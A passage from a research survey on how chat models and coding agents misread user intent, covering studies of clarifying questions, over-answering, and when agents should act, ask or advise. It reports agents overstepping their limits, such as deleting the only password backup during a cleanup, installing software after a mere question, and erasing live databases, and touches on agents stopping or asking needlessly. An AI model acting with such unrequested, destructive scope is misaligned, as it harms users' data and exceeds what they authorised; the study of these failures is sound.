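The researchers also counted the replies in the preference data that contained a question. Questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. If questions occurred independently in the two replies of a pair, a reply with a question would lose to one without about 58% of the time. That is close to the 60% in the earlier example, so a preference of this size could have a large effect after optimization. But the count doesn't show that the judges disliked the questions themselves. Weaker models may have written more of the replies with questions, and the judges may have disliked something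 else about those replies.

### Asking too little and misunderstanding

A shortage of grounding acts doesn't prove that a model has misread a speech act. GPT-3.5 may have recognized that the person with the new job was expressing sadness and still offered its remark about communication. A model can also misread a message and still ask many questions. If a writer announces a plan to rewrite a chapter and the model replies, "Which scene should I start with?", that question is a grounding act, but it also takes over the writer's work.

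There is also some evidence that training *improves* the understanding of implied meaning. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested models on 600 exchanges in which someone answers a yes-or-no question indirectly. For example, when Esther invites Juan to a party on Friday and he replies that he has to work, he means no. The researchers checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to "which means no" than to "which means yes". They couldn't see the probabilities for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, so they had those models write the answer.

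| Type of model | Accuracy without examples |
|---|---|
| Base models | 51–61% |
| Fine-tuned on dialogue | 53% |
| Fine-tuned with one instruction per dataset | 56–61% |
| Fine-tuned with a separate instruction for each example | 60–82% |
| People (average) | 86% |

GPT-4 scored highest, at 81.8%, and did as well as people when it reasoned step by step first. The models in that group had been through the kind of training that produces chat assistants. All but one did clearly better than the base models, which suggests that such training did not damage their grasp of what people mean.

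OpenAI hasn't published exactly how it trained these models, so the gains could come from better data or larger size. The group also mixes instruction tuning with preference training, and the test can't separate their effects. A more important limitation for statements of intent is that every item was an answer to a question. A model might correctly interpret "I have to work" as no and still treat "I have to rewrite this chapter" as a request.

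Together with the fall in agreement during DPO, these results fit response failure somewhat better than recognition failure. Herlihy and colleagues found a similar pattern with vague requests. A classifier built on a language model judged that more than 23% of 600 messages to an open assistant lacked information needed for a good answer. GPT-4 could ask sensible questions when told to, but by default it mostly answered directly, even when the request was badly incomplete. Models apparently could detect missing information and ask for it, but didn't combine these abilities without a prompt.

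The experiments on sycophancy described earlier found that models assume too readily that users want validation, so preference training could strengthen a wrong assumption about users as well as a bad habit of replying. Neither the kappa scores nor the question counts distinguish between the two.

### Over-answering in real chats

In the simulated conversations, models played supporters, teachers and persuaders, which isn't how most people use them. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) uses logs of real conversations with OpenAI models, from the public WildChat collection and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. It compares them with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns.

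They added a category called overresponse, for replies that include more than the other person reasonably asked for. In their illustration, a user asks for a story, and the assistant explains how to plan one and then gives an example story. Overresponses made up 45% of the models' turns and 5% of the turns by people playing the assistant. This is the most direct measure of unrequested help in these studies, although most overresponses presumably gave extra help to someone who had asked for some, rather than help to someone who had asked for none.

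Models may ask few clarifying questions partly because of the assistant's role. The claim that they clarify a third as often as humans is based on models clarifying in 2% of their turns and users in 6%. People playing the assistant also clarified in only 2% of their turns, although the comparison is loose because their users had simpler needs, such as finding a hotel.

Models also produced many acknowledgements in these logs, whereas GPT-3.5 had produced few in the simulations. Much of the difference comes from how the two studies defined an acknowledgement. The later study included replies that repeat the instruction back ("I can help you write a story") before carrying it out. Shaikh and colleagues say such replies give a false sense of understanding, and users had to correct or rephrase themselves in 23% of their turns with models, compared with 7% with a human assistant.

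The team then built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. Some are clear and need only an answer. After others, the user was likely to correct the model or add detail, so a good reply would first ask a question. One such message is "I need to remove a heart", which could come from a surgeon, a web designer or someone playing cards. Models up to the generation of o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled 96% of the clear messages properly and about 2% of the rest. They scored 23% overall, below the 33% expected from random choice.

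These results establish that models answered too readily, but not that preference training was the cause, because the logs contain no versions of the same model from before that training. The researchers mention another possible cause, which is that models without any instruction training already tend to follow instructions, probably because the text they learn from contains so many instructional articles. The base Llama model asked few follow-up questions, which fits that explanation well.

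### Telling the model to ask

If a model can recognise when to ask but doesn't by default, an instruction should help. In simulated conversations, *Grounding Gaps* told GPT-3.5 to clarify when necessary, ask follow-up questions and show empathy, but not to overdo any of these. The model's rate of follow-up questions in emotional support rose from 10.8% to 42.3%, about one and a half times the human supporters' rate.

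The instruction made the model ask too many questions, but it also improved the timing of its follow-up questions, the most common kind. For these, kappa agreement with people more than doubled, from 12.5 to 26.4, compared with 36 between pairs of human professionals. The researchers describe the gain in agreement as minimal, which is true for acknowledgements, where kappa rose from 3.1 to 5.0, and for clarifying questions, where it fell slightly below zero.

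Herlihy and colleagues had more success when they told GPT-4 to ask about important factors only if the user hadn't specified them, and otherwise to answer. In simulated requests for film recommendations, this produced better suggestions when the request was very incomplete and made little difference when it was complete. The simulated users answered every question patiently, which real users may not do.

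### Rewarding what happens later

If single-turn rating causes the problem, judging replies by their later consequences should reduce it. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) tested this on ambiguous factual questions. They first taught three small models to ask clarifying questions, then generated six candidate questions for each input and ranked them in different ways.

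One ranking came from a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences. For another, a simulated user answered each clarifying question, the model gave its final answer, and the candidate scored well if that answer was the one the user wanted. The researchers then trained the models with DPO on each ranking. The scores below measure how well the final answers matched what different users wanted, out of 100.

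| Model | Before DPO | Single-turn ranking | Later-turn ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Preferences based on later turns improved all three models by five to seven points. Single-turn preferences improved Llama 2 by about two points and Gemma by less than one, and made Llama 3 slightly worse. This supports the second premise, but the later-turn ranking used the dataset's correct answers, which the single-turn reward model did not have, so some of the advantage may come from knowing what the user wanted rather than from looking further ahead.

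Every model in that comparison always asked a question, so the comparison measured which question to ask, not whether to ask one. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to choose between asking and answering. Llama 2's choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It did better at recognising when a direct answer would be correct, at 61.9% against 55.4%. Rewarding later turns improved the model's questions much more than its judgement of when to ask them.

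In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to longer tasks. They rewarded each reply according to the expected value of the whole conversation that follows it. To estimate this, they had GPT-4o-mini play a user with a hidden goal and continue the conversation for a few turns. They then scored the result for task success and for how engaging it was, with a penalty for length.

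They trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on editing documents, writing code and solving mathematics problems. The best version raised accuracy in mathematics from 11.0% to 16.5%, while prompting the original model to ask more questions raised it only to 12.5%. In a study of 201 people writing documents with an AI assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut writing time by 10.4%.

The most relevant result comes from the document task, which compared rewards for the immediate reply with rewards that accounted for the next one to three turns. The forward-looking rewards produced better documents, shorter conversations and more interaction. One of the immediate rewards had the same components as the forward-looking ones, so the difference is better evidence for the second premise than Zhang and colleagues' comparison. The gain in interaction is less informative because the reward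 included a score for it.

Neither remedy addresses the first premise. Zhang and colleagues' simulated users all asked questions, and Wu and colleagues gave all of theirs a task to complete, so a reply that offered no help could never get a high reward. The CollabLLM model also volunteers suggestions, such as adding personal anecdotes to an article. A writer who wants a collaborator may welcome them, but one who has just said they plan to write this evening might get a question about tone and an idea for the opening when "Good luck!" would have been enough.

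## Advice instead of action, and action instead of advice, in software agents

A writer who gets unwanted tips from a chat model can ignore them. If the model can also edit the manuscript, it may overwrite a chapter because of the same misreading. Developers call a model with such access an agent. It acts through tools, such as commands for editing files, running programs or sending email, and may use dozens of them before reporting back.

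An agent can also make the opposite mistake and describe an edit that the user wanted it to make. The user then has to make the change by hand or ask again. Most of the evidence on both errors comes from coding agents such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, which read, edit and run a programmer's code.

### Two opposite defaults

In its 2025 prompting guide for Claude 4 models, Anthropic warned developers that if a user says "can you suggest some changes", Claude will sometimes only suggest them, even when the user wanted Claude to make them. Anthropic recommends naming the action, as in "Change this function to improve its performance."

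A model that responds to "suggest" with suggestions is doing what the user literally asked. A user who says "suggest" but hopes for edits is relying on the agent to do more than that, like a customer who asks where the steaks are and hopes the clerk will fetch some. These models often stop at the literal request, probably because Anthropic trained them to follow instructions precisely.

The guide also includes two system prompts, which are instructions that a developer places ahead of the conversation. They push in opposite directions.

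| | Action by default | Advice by default |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Make changes, don't just suggest them | Leave files alone unless the user clearly asks for changes |
| If the user's intent is unclear | Infer the most useful likely action and go ahead | Give information and recommendations |
| Error this makes likelier | Action instead of advice | Advice instead of action |

Each prompt mainly sets what the model does when it is unsure what the user wants. Neither gives the model new evidence about a particular user's intent, so each reduces one error but increases the other. The action prompt does instruct the model to infer whether the user intends an edit, but a model that could do this reliably would have little need for a default.

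The current version, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2 and keeps the warning and both prompts almost unchanged. It adds a warning that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to system prompts than earlier models did, so wording that once made a model use its tools often enough may now make it use them too often. As a result, a prompt that gets an older model to act instead of only giving advice can make a newer model act when the user only wanted advice. Anthropic suggests replacing phrases like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when" with "Use this tool when".

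### Instructions the user doesn't see

Someone who uses a finished coding agent doesn't write its system prompt and usually never sees it. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, captured the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. In one request from Claude Code, the user's sentence made up 0.03% of the text. Most of the rest was instructions and descriptions of tools. (The sentence was a five-word test message, so a real user's share would normally be larger.)

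These instructions change between releases, so the same sentence from a user could produce advice in one release and an edit in the next, even if the model stayed the same. For the four open-source agents, which include Codex, Paixão and colleagues found a direct explanation for only 48% of the changes they examined.

In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco describes a week in which Claude Code kept starting unapproved work. Milco then found a paragraph in the program telling the model that the user is not watching and can't answer questions. It continues, "For reversible actions that follow from the original request, proceed without asking."

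Milco was watching and could have answered. The program adds the paragraph only in some configurations, so many users may never be affected. The paragraph suits a job that runs overnight, but when the user is at the keyboard, it rules out asking them, which is the easiest way to settle an ambiguous message. Milco overrode it with an instruction to let the user make every technical decision that has more than one defensible answer, which could easily produce more questions than most people would tolerate.

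### A question that sets off an edit

Cursor users have complained about the reverse of the problem in Anthropic's guide. In a feature request on Cursor's forum, *Improve AI's Ability to Distinguish Between When the User Only Wants to Discuss…*, a user says that when asked which database would be best for a project, Cursor often discusses the options correctly but then immediately starts implementing its recommendation. The user was still weighing the options and found this disruptive.

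The agent recognised the question and answered it, but then acted as if the user had also asked it to install a database, presumably because people who ask about databases tend to want one. The user probably did plan to install one eventually, but wanted to choose it first. Anthropic's action prompt could make this mistake more likely, because installing the recommended database is a fairly obvious "useful likely action".

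### How often programmers stop or correct an agent

One forum post can't show how common the problem is. For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who let a logging tool publish their work with coding agents. In the roughly 69% that used Claude Code, they measured how often users and the agent stopped or corrected each other.

| What happened | Share of turns |
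|---|---|
| The user interrupted the agent | 4.5% |
| The user pushed back in the next message | 45.7% |
| Either of these | 50.2% |
| The agent stopped to ask for clarification | About 3% |

The 50% figure counts pushback of any kind, so it doesn't measure how often agents misread requests. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to sort the pushback into corrections, rejections and reports that something didn't work, and none of these categories separates misread requests from other problems. "The tests are failing" counts as pushback even if the agent understood the request correctly. So does "actually, let's do X instead" from a user who has had a better idea. The sorting was also rough. On 100 test messages, the model's labels matched the researchers' 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback at all.

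In the same study, the most common specific purpose of a prompt was to understand existing code, at 18.2%, compared with 12.1% for creating new code. Nearly a fifth of prompts therefore give an agent the chance to make Cursor's mistake of editing code in response to a question. But users interrupted and pushed back less after prompts about understanding or testing code than after prompts about writing it. This suggests that unwanted edits after a question cause only a minority of the interruptions and pushback, although writing code also gives an agent many more ways to go wrong.

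Interruptions often came just as an agent was about to move from planning to editing. The command that ends Claude Code's planning stage accounted for 0.1% of all tool calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Some users who interrupted at this point may have wanted only a plan, while others probably disliked the one they got.

In one session, the user asked the agent to update a README, the file that introduces a project. The agent started running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. The agent was right that the user wanted action but carried out the wrong action.

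The worst misreadings may be missing from the data. The collection includes a session only when the programmer saves some work from it, so a programmer who threw everything away and gave up would often leave no record.

### The wrong act and the wrong scope

An agent can also recognise correctly that the user wants action and then do too much.

| Message | What the agent does | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
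| "Can you suggest some changes?" (from a user who wants edits) | Lists some changes | Advice instead of action |
| "Which database would be best?" | Recommends one and installs it | Action instead of advice |
| "Fix this bug." | Fixes it and reorganises the file | Right act, too wide a scope |
| "Tidy up this folder." | Deletes the junk and a backup of the passwords | Right act, too wide a scope |

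A rule against changing files without a clear request might prevent the database installation. It would do little to protect the folder, because the user clearly asked the agent to delete things. Anthropic therefore offers a separate scope prompt instructing the model to make only changes that are requested or clearly necessary. The company recommends it for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which tend to create extra files and add features nobody asked for.

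*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for errors of scope. The paper calls an action overeager if it changes something or reads sensitive data and the request didn't authorise it, even implicitly. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to clean up a folder of five files: two junk files, two project files, and the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

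The researchers wrote 76 scenarios by hand, each in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt included a statement of what the user had authorised. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models.

| Model inside Claude Code | Overeager runs with the statement | Overeager runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

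The rise from 0.0% to 17.1% amounts to 13 scenarios and comes from a model Anthropic didn't make. The size of the effect is also uncertain. When Qu and colleagues also varied the wording, files and other features across 500 scenarios, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. In a repeat of the small test, MiniMax's rate without the statement was 6.6%, compared with 21.1% the first time.

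Qu and colleagues treat the result mainly as a warning about benchmarks. If the prompt lists what is allowed, the test measures whether an agent can follow a list, not whether it can work out the limits of a request. The result also suggests a quick precaution for users, which is to state the limits in the request, as in "delete only the temporary files".

The program around the model mattered even more. On the 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an overeager action in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code, 10.4% inside Gemini CLI, 5.4% inside Codex and 1.1% inside OpenHands, an open agent that asks before it continues. This caution didn't seem to stop OpenHands from completing many tasks. Across the three models it completed 74.8%, compared with 69.9% for Claude Code, although the OpenHands figures exclude runs that timed out. The agents ran with the permission gate off, so in ordinary use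 some of these actions would have needed approval.

### When agents ask before acting

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) tested whether agents adapt to what different users ask for. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, attempted 74 tasks in a web browser. Each task came as an original instruction and as requests from four simulated users of different ages and backgrounds, who put it in their own words and answered the agent's questions. In 36 of the tasks, the agent had to act on a copy of a real website, for example by sending an email or booking a stay.

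On these action tasks, the agents asked a question 78% of the time when the user wanted to review something first, and 16% of the time when the user told them to act. In the first group, they were mostly asking for confirmation. The models respond to an explicit signal about whether to go ahead, much as the newer models mostly stopped solving problems for people who had written "I don't want advice".

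Many requests don't make clear whether the user wants advice or action. GPT-6 Astra completed 15% of action tasks when the user only asked for help, compared with 58% when it was given the original instructions. The agent may have explained tasks to users who wanted them done, but some of these users may have wanted only an explanation. The completion score can't distinguish these cases because the automatic checker was written for the original instructions.

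Li and colleagues show that the score can be misleading. One simulated user, an older person hiring a freelancer, wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent anything. The agent stopped before sending the offer, so the checker recorded a failure, but the user gave the agent five out of five. Of the 343 action cases that scored worse than the original instruction, 138 were correct stops like this one. In about 119 others, the agent stopped before the final step although the user hadn't asked it to stop. In some of those, the agent probably gave advice instead of acting, and in others it may have got stuck.

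### How sure an agent should be

The rule from the example of the unwanted rewrite applies to agents too, with the harms now in minutes. If *p* is the probability that the user wants action, *b* the time that wanted action saves compared with advice, and *c* the time that unwanted action wastes, acting beats advising when

*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

Suppose an agent saves the user 5 minutes by making an edit the user wants. If an unwanted edit touches several files and takes 30 minutes to find and undo, the agent should be at least 86% sure the user wants the edit before making it. If the user can undo the edit with one command and loses only a minute, 17% is enough. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that developers can make it reasonable for an agent to act by making edits easy to undo, even if the model gets no better at telling what users want.

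The agent can also ask. Suppose a question takes *q* = 1 minute of the user's time, the user answers correctly, and the agent then does the right thing. Asking then saves an expected *pb* − *q* minutes compared with advising. The table gives the expected minutes saved by each option.

| Probability that the user wants action | Act, if a mistake costs 30 minutes | Act, if a mistake costs 1 minute | Ask | Advise |
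|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −26.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 50% | −12.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 98% | 4.3 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 0 |

Asking is better than advising when *p* is above *q*/*b*, which is 20% here. It is better than acting when *p* is below 1 − *q*/*c*, which is 97% if a mistake wastes 30 minutes. In that case, the agent should ask when *p* is between 20% and 97%. If a mistake wastes only a minute, asking is never the best option, because the question takes as much time as the mistake would waste.

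In general, asking a question can be the best choice only if it takes less time than *bc*/(*b* + *c*). That limit is about 4.3 minutes for the mistake that wastes more time and 50 seconds for the one that wastes less.

When the user is away, a question or a piece of advice may sit unread for an hour, so acting on a correct guess saves much more time. If *b* rises to 60 minutes and *c* stays at 30, the threshold for acting falls from 86% to 33%. This is the best justification for the paragraph Milco found, and it applies only if the user really is away.

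Some mistakes waste far more than 30 minutes. Qu and colleagues mention a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and a Cursor agent that erased a company's live database and its backup in 2026. If a mistake wastes 50 hours and a correct guess still saves 5 minutes, the agent would need to be 99.8% sure before acting, and no model interprets ambiguous messages that reliably.

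Fixed rules make more sense in such cases. Anthropic offers a prompt that lets the model edit files and run tests freely but requires it to ask before deleting files or posting anything others can see. Its recommended prompt for payments forbids the model to send money, even if a person says they have approved it. Anthropic warns that this prompt doesn't enforce anything, and tells developers to have a person approve each call to any tool that can move money.

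### "I want this function to be faster"

Both companies have published guidance relevant to this statement. A programmer who types it into a coding agent with the file open probably wants an edit, but may instead want to know why the function is slow or be explaining what they plan to work on next.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, tells them to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

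An agent that followed this guidance would probably find the slow part, edit that one function and run the tests. But if the faster version rounds numbers differently, or requires changes to every file that uses the function, the agent would be guessing what the programmer will accept, so it should ask.

Anthropic's prompting guide leaves more of the choice to the developer. With the action prompt, the agent would infer that an edit is the most useful response and make it. With the advice prompt, it would report what is slow and recommend a fix, because the programmer hasn't explicitly asked for a change. With neither prompt, it's unclear what the agent would do, because the programmer's sentence falls between the guide's two examples, "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?" and "Change this function to improve its performance."

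OpenAI's guidance focuses mostly on *c*, the harm from being wrong, while Anthropic's two prompts set a default for when *p* is uncertain, regardless of *c*. The advice prompt would stop the agent from making even a harmless one-line edit. The action prompt would let it make a potentially harmful change on a guess, unless the developer adds the separate prompt about actions that are hard to undo. For this sentence, OpenAI's approach seems better, because a small edit to one function is usually easy to reverse. But "as appropriate" leaves the model to decide how much doubt justifies a question, and neither company specifies a threshold.

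An agent has to keep guessing what the user wants after it starts work. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that when Claude meets something the user's instructions don't cover, it acts on its best guess, and that longer jobs contain more of these unknowns. An agent that spends two hours on a slow function may therefore understand the first message correctly and still produce something the programmer didn't want.

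### The case against frequent questions

Agents ask for clarification in only 3% of turns, while users push back in almost half. Li and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before it acted, but this didn't help. The model asked 2.4 questions per task and took 9.5 more steps, and its average completion score on the simulated users' requests went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference small enough to be chance. On action tasks with the original instruction, which was already complete, its score fell from 0.583 to 0.472.

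One reason is that models often ask about the wrong thing. When they weren't required to ask, the nine models asked 609 questions. Only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said and 23% had nothing to do with the task's requirements. Training can improve a model's questions, but most of the questions these recent models asked would have wasted a real user's time.

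Users' answers can also mislead the agent. In one task the agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users said 2025 or 2026. The website had data only for 2024, so all four runs failed. With the original instruction, the agent succeeded without asking. Real users might have known the right year, or noticed the problem and said so, but they too sometimes answer questions without thinking.

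Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 sessions from SWE-chat and found that 56% of first instructions left out something the work turned out to need. Of the useful requirements users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project.

In one example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The payment records show that the first attempt has usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. Asking the owner wouldn't reveal this because the owner hasn't looked at the records, but an agent that reads them can avoid the problem.

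Agents aren't yet good at finding missing details for themselves either. Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks in which the project contained everything the instruction left out. Eight leading models succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often with the partial instruction than with a complete one. An agent that asks fewer questions therefore has to investigate more, or it will make mistakes without checking with the user.

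Frequent questions can also make users less careful, which the one-minute estimate leaves out. A programmer who has approved twenty harmless edits in a row is likely to approve the next without reading it, even if it deletes the passwords. An agent that asks only about expensive or irreversible steps gives the user a better reason to pay attention.

Most of these objections concern questions about *how* to do a task. They apply much less to "Do you want me to change this, or just explain it?", because the user nearly always knows the answer and an agent can't find it in the project's files. Cursor could have asked this after recommending a database, and answering would have taken the user a few seconds.

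## How wrong readings of intent are measured

Researchers have four main ways to check whether a model has misread a user's intent. They can ask the model to label the intent of a message, or judge the reply it writes without being asked for a label. They can compare its behaviour on matched messages that differ only in whether they state an intention or ask for help. They can also search chat logs for users who corrected the model.

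| Method | What it can detect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a label | Recognition failure | Whether the model's replies follow its labels |
| Judging free replies | Replies that don't fit the message | Whether recognition failure or response failure caused them |
| Comparing matched messages | Labels or replies that stay the same when the force changes | The cause, if the researcher collects only replies |
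| Counting user corrections | Misreadings that a real user objected to | The cause, and any misreading the user let pass |

No single method can establish response failure, because doing so requires both a label for a message and a free reply to it. Few studies collect both.

### False triggers, missed requests and Cohen's kappa

The model from the earlier base-rate example treats every message as a request. If 90 of 100 messages are requests and 10 are announcements, its accuracy is 90% and it misses no requests. But its false-trigger rate, the share of non-requests that it treats as requests, is 100%.

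Cohen's kappa exposes this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often the model's labels match the correct ones, and *p*ₑ is how often they would match if the model handed out the same number of each label at random. This model uses only one label, so *p*ₑ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Its actual agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. Another model could have the same accuracy and be much more useful:

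| | Calls everything a request | Tries to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Requests labelled correctly | 90 of 90 | 84 of 90 |
| Announcements labelled correctly | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Missed requests | 0% | 6.7% |
| False triggers | 100% | 40% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.49 |

Kappa can also make raters look worse than they are. If two people each find three announcements among 100 messages, with none in common, they agree on 94 messages but their kappa is about −0.03. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported plain percentage agreement for this reason. But 94% agreement hides that these two raters did not agree on any announcement. Reporting the false-trigger and missed-request rates separately avoids both problems.

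### Asking people and models for a label

For *Implicature in Interaction* (2025, revised 2026), Hota and Jokinen wrote 30 messages like those people send to chat models, ten in each of three classes.

| Class | What the sender wants | Example from their labelling rules |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | Facts or an explanation | "I keep hearing about X and I do not get it" |
| Direction-seeking | Guidance, next steps or action | "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" |
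| Expressive | Acknowledgement of a feeling or opinion | "I feel so relieved today" |

Fifty-one people received a short definition of each class and labeled every message. Their agreement was only 0.414 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Pairs of raters chose the same class 61% of the time, compared with about 34% expected by chance. On the message that divided people most, the most popular label got 43% of the votes, so most raters did not choose the "correct" answer.

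Five models then labelled the same messages. GPT-4o matched the most common human label on 26 of the 30 (87%), GPT-4 on 22, Mistral 7B on 16, Llama 2 on 15 and GPT-3.5 on 10, the number expected from guessing. GPT-4o did better than the average human rater. Pairs of raters disagreed so often that the average rater can't have matched the most common label on more than about 79% of the messages.

In a second experiment, 84 people rated replies from five models on a five-point scale. Replies scored higher when Hota and Jokinen had given the model a short definition of the message's class. For expressive messages, the definition raised relevance by 0.36 points and quality by 0.33. For information-seeking messages, it raised quality by only 0.07, which could easily be chance. When 29 other people compared ten pairs of replies, they chose the reply written with the definition 67.6% of the time.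 The researchers drew those pairs from cases where ratings had differed by more than two points, so the preference may well be smaller for typical replies.

The experiment is a useful test of whether adding definitions helps, but the gain doesn't show whether they fixed a failure to recognize intent or a failure to respond to it. If missing labels were the whole problem, GPT-4o should have gained least, because it already labels these messages well. The study found no clear difference between models in how much they gained, though it may have been too small to detect one. The definitions also included advice on how to reply, such as "provide actionable steps or directions" for direction-seeking messages, so they could have improved replies without improving recognition.

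All the models are now old. A bigger problem for statements of intent is that none of the three classes fits them. A rater who saw "I want to rewrite this chapter tonight" would have to call it direction-seeking, which implies a request, or expressive, which implies that the user mainly wants to share a feeling. Direction-seeking also covers both "advise me" and "do it for me", so a model could confuse the two and still get a perfect score. The labelling prompt also had models imagine two people texting each other, although people may want different things from a friend and from an AI.

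### Keeping the words and changing the situation

A model can often label a message correctly by reacting to words such as "stuck" or "relieved". *DRInQ* prevents this by putting the same question in different situations. It uses GPT-4o to write situations that give each of 300 everyday questions at least five different meanings. The wrong answers to each item are mostly the right answers for the same question in other situations, so a model can't pick the correct one from the question's wording alone.

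In one *DRInQ* item, a child is struggling with heavy groceries and an older sibling asks, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." A model that reads too much into remarks could also mistake a plan for a request, although *DRInQ* doesn't test that. Better prompts, including one that led the model through the reasoning of a cooperative listener, raised GPT-5 nano's accuracy on the full set from 41% to 73% but made little difference to larger models.

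The creators kept an item only if at least four of five people agreed on its meaning. This makes the scoring fairer but removes the messages best answered with a clarifying question. The multiple-choice format also gives the model the correct reading as one of its options, whereas when a user announces something in a chat, the model has to come up with that reading itself.

### Speech that asks the assistant for nothing

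Voice assistants hear people talking to each other, to themselves and on television, so false triggers are a bigger problem for them than for text chat. *Omni Demand Understanding* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a benchmark of 2,078 scenes in Chinese and English. In 1,631 scenes the user wants something from the assistant, and in 447 somebody says something that only resembles a request. Most of the scenes are AI-generated, but 30 actors recorded 277 of them. About two thirds of all the scenes are videos with sound, and the rest are sound only.

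For each scene, a model has to answer five questions. The weights show how much each contributes to the overall score.

| Question | How the researchers score it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user want anything from the assistant? | Macro-F1, which averages performance on scenes with and without a request | 15% |
| What does the user want, and what context does that depend on? | Share of key facts the model's answer includes | 60% |
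| When did the user ask? | Overlap with the correct time span | 10% |
| What were the exact words? | Errors in the transcript | 10% |
| Who was speaking? | Accuracy on details such as age group | 5% |

The study tested 14 models, two of them on sound only. Eleven had false-trigger rates above 50%. The next table compares four of the better models.

| Model | False triggers (video / sound only) | Key facts recovered (video / sound only) |
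|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 27.5% / 16.0% | 60.2% / 66.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.6% / 31.7% | 63.4% / 70.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 73.8% / 55.3% | 65.8% / 71.5% |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | 82.2% / 80.7% | 64.1% / 78.0% |

Of the 14 models, Seed 2.0 Lite was the best at working out what users wanted in the sound-only scenes, but it found a request in four-fifths of the scenes that contained none. It still had the highest overall sound-only score, because deciding whether there is a request counts for only 15% of that score. A developer who chose a model by that score would get one that often interrupts users who haven't asked for help.

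Wording explains some of these errors. When a scene without a request contained a question, a command or a complaint, models' false-trigger rates were on average 11.5 percentage points higher than usual. When users made a request indirectly, the share of key facts that models recovered was 7.2 points lower in videos and 8.2 points lower in sound-only scenes. Both results suggest that models rely too much on whether speech sounds like a request. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had the fewest false triggers overall, did 26 points worse than its average when the apparent request came from a television or a background speaker.

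The rates don't show how often assistants make mistakes in people's homes. Chen and colleagues rejected scripts in which the words alone made it obvious that nobody wanted the assistant, so the remaining scenes are unusually hard. Their reasons for not counting an apparent request include speech addressed to someone else, withdrawn requests, and jokes or quotations, but none covers a user telling the assistant about a plan. The assistant is also supposed to stay silent in scenes without a request, which an ordinary text chat model can't do.

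In a further experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro replied to scenes both with and without being given the correct description of what the user wanted. Human judges, who didn't know which reply was which, saw no difference in 40% of comparisons. In the rest, they preferred the reply written with the description 85.8% of the time. This result is stronger than Hota and Jokinen's, partly because the description also supplied details such as which object the user meant.

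### Judging replies, alone and in pairs

Judging free replies gets closer to what users experience, but the researcher has to decide in advance what a good reply would be. *Wrong intent inference is measurable*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a small test of this kind, with 40 conversations in Russian and 40 in English. In some, the user only corrects a detail ("not 2024, 2025") or quotes something the assistant said. In others, the user picks one of the options already given ("PowerShell"), and the assistant should proceed with the task.

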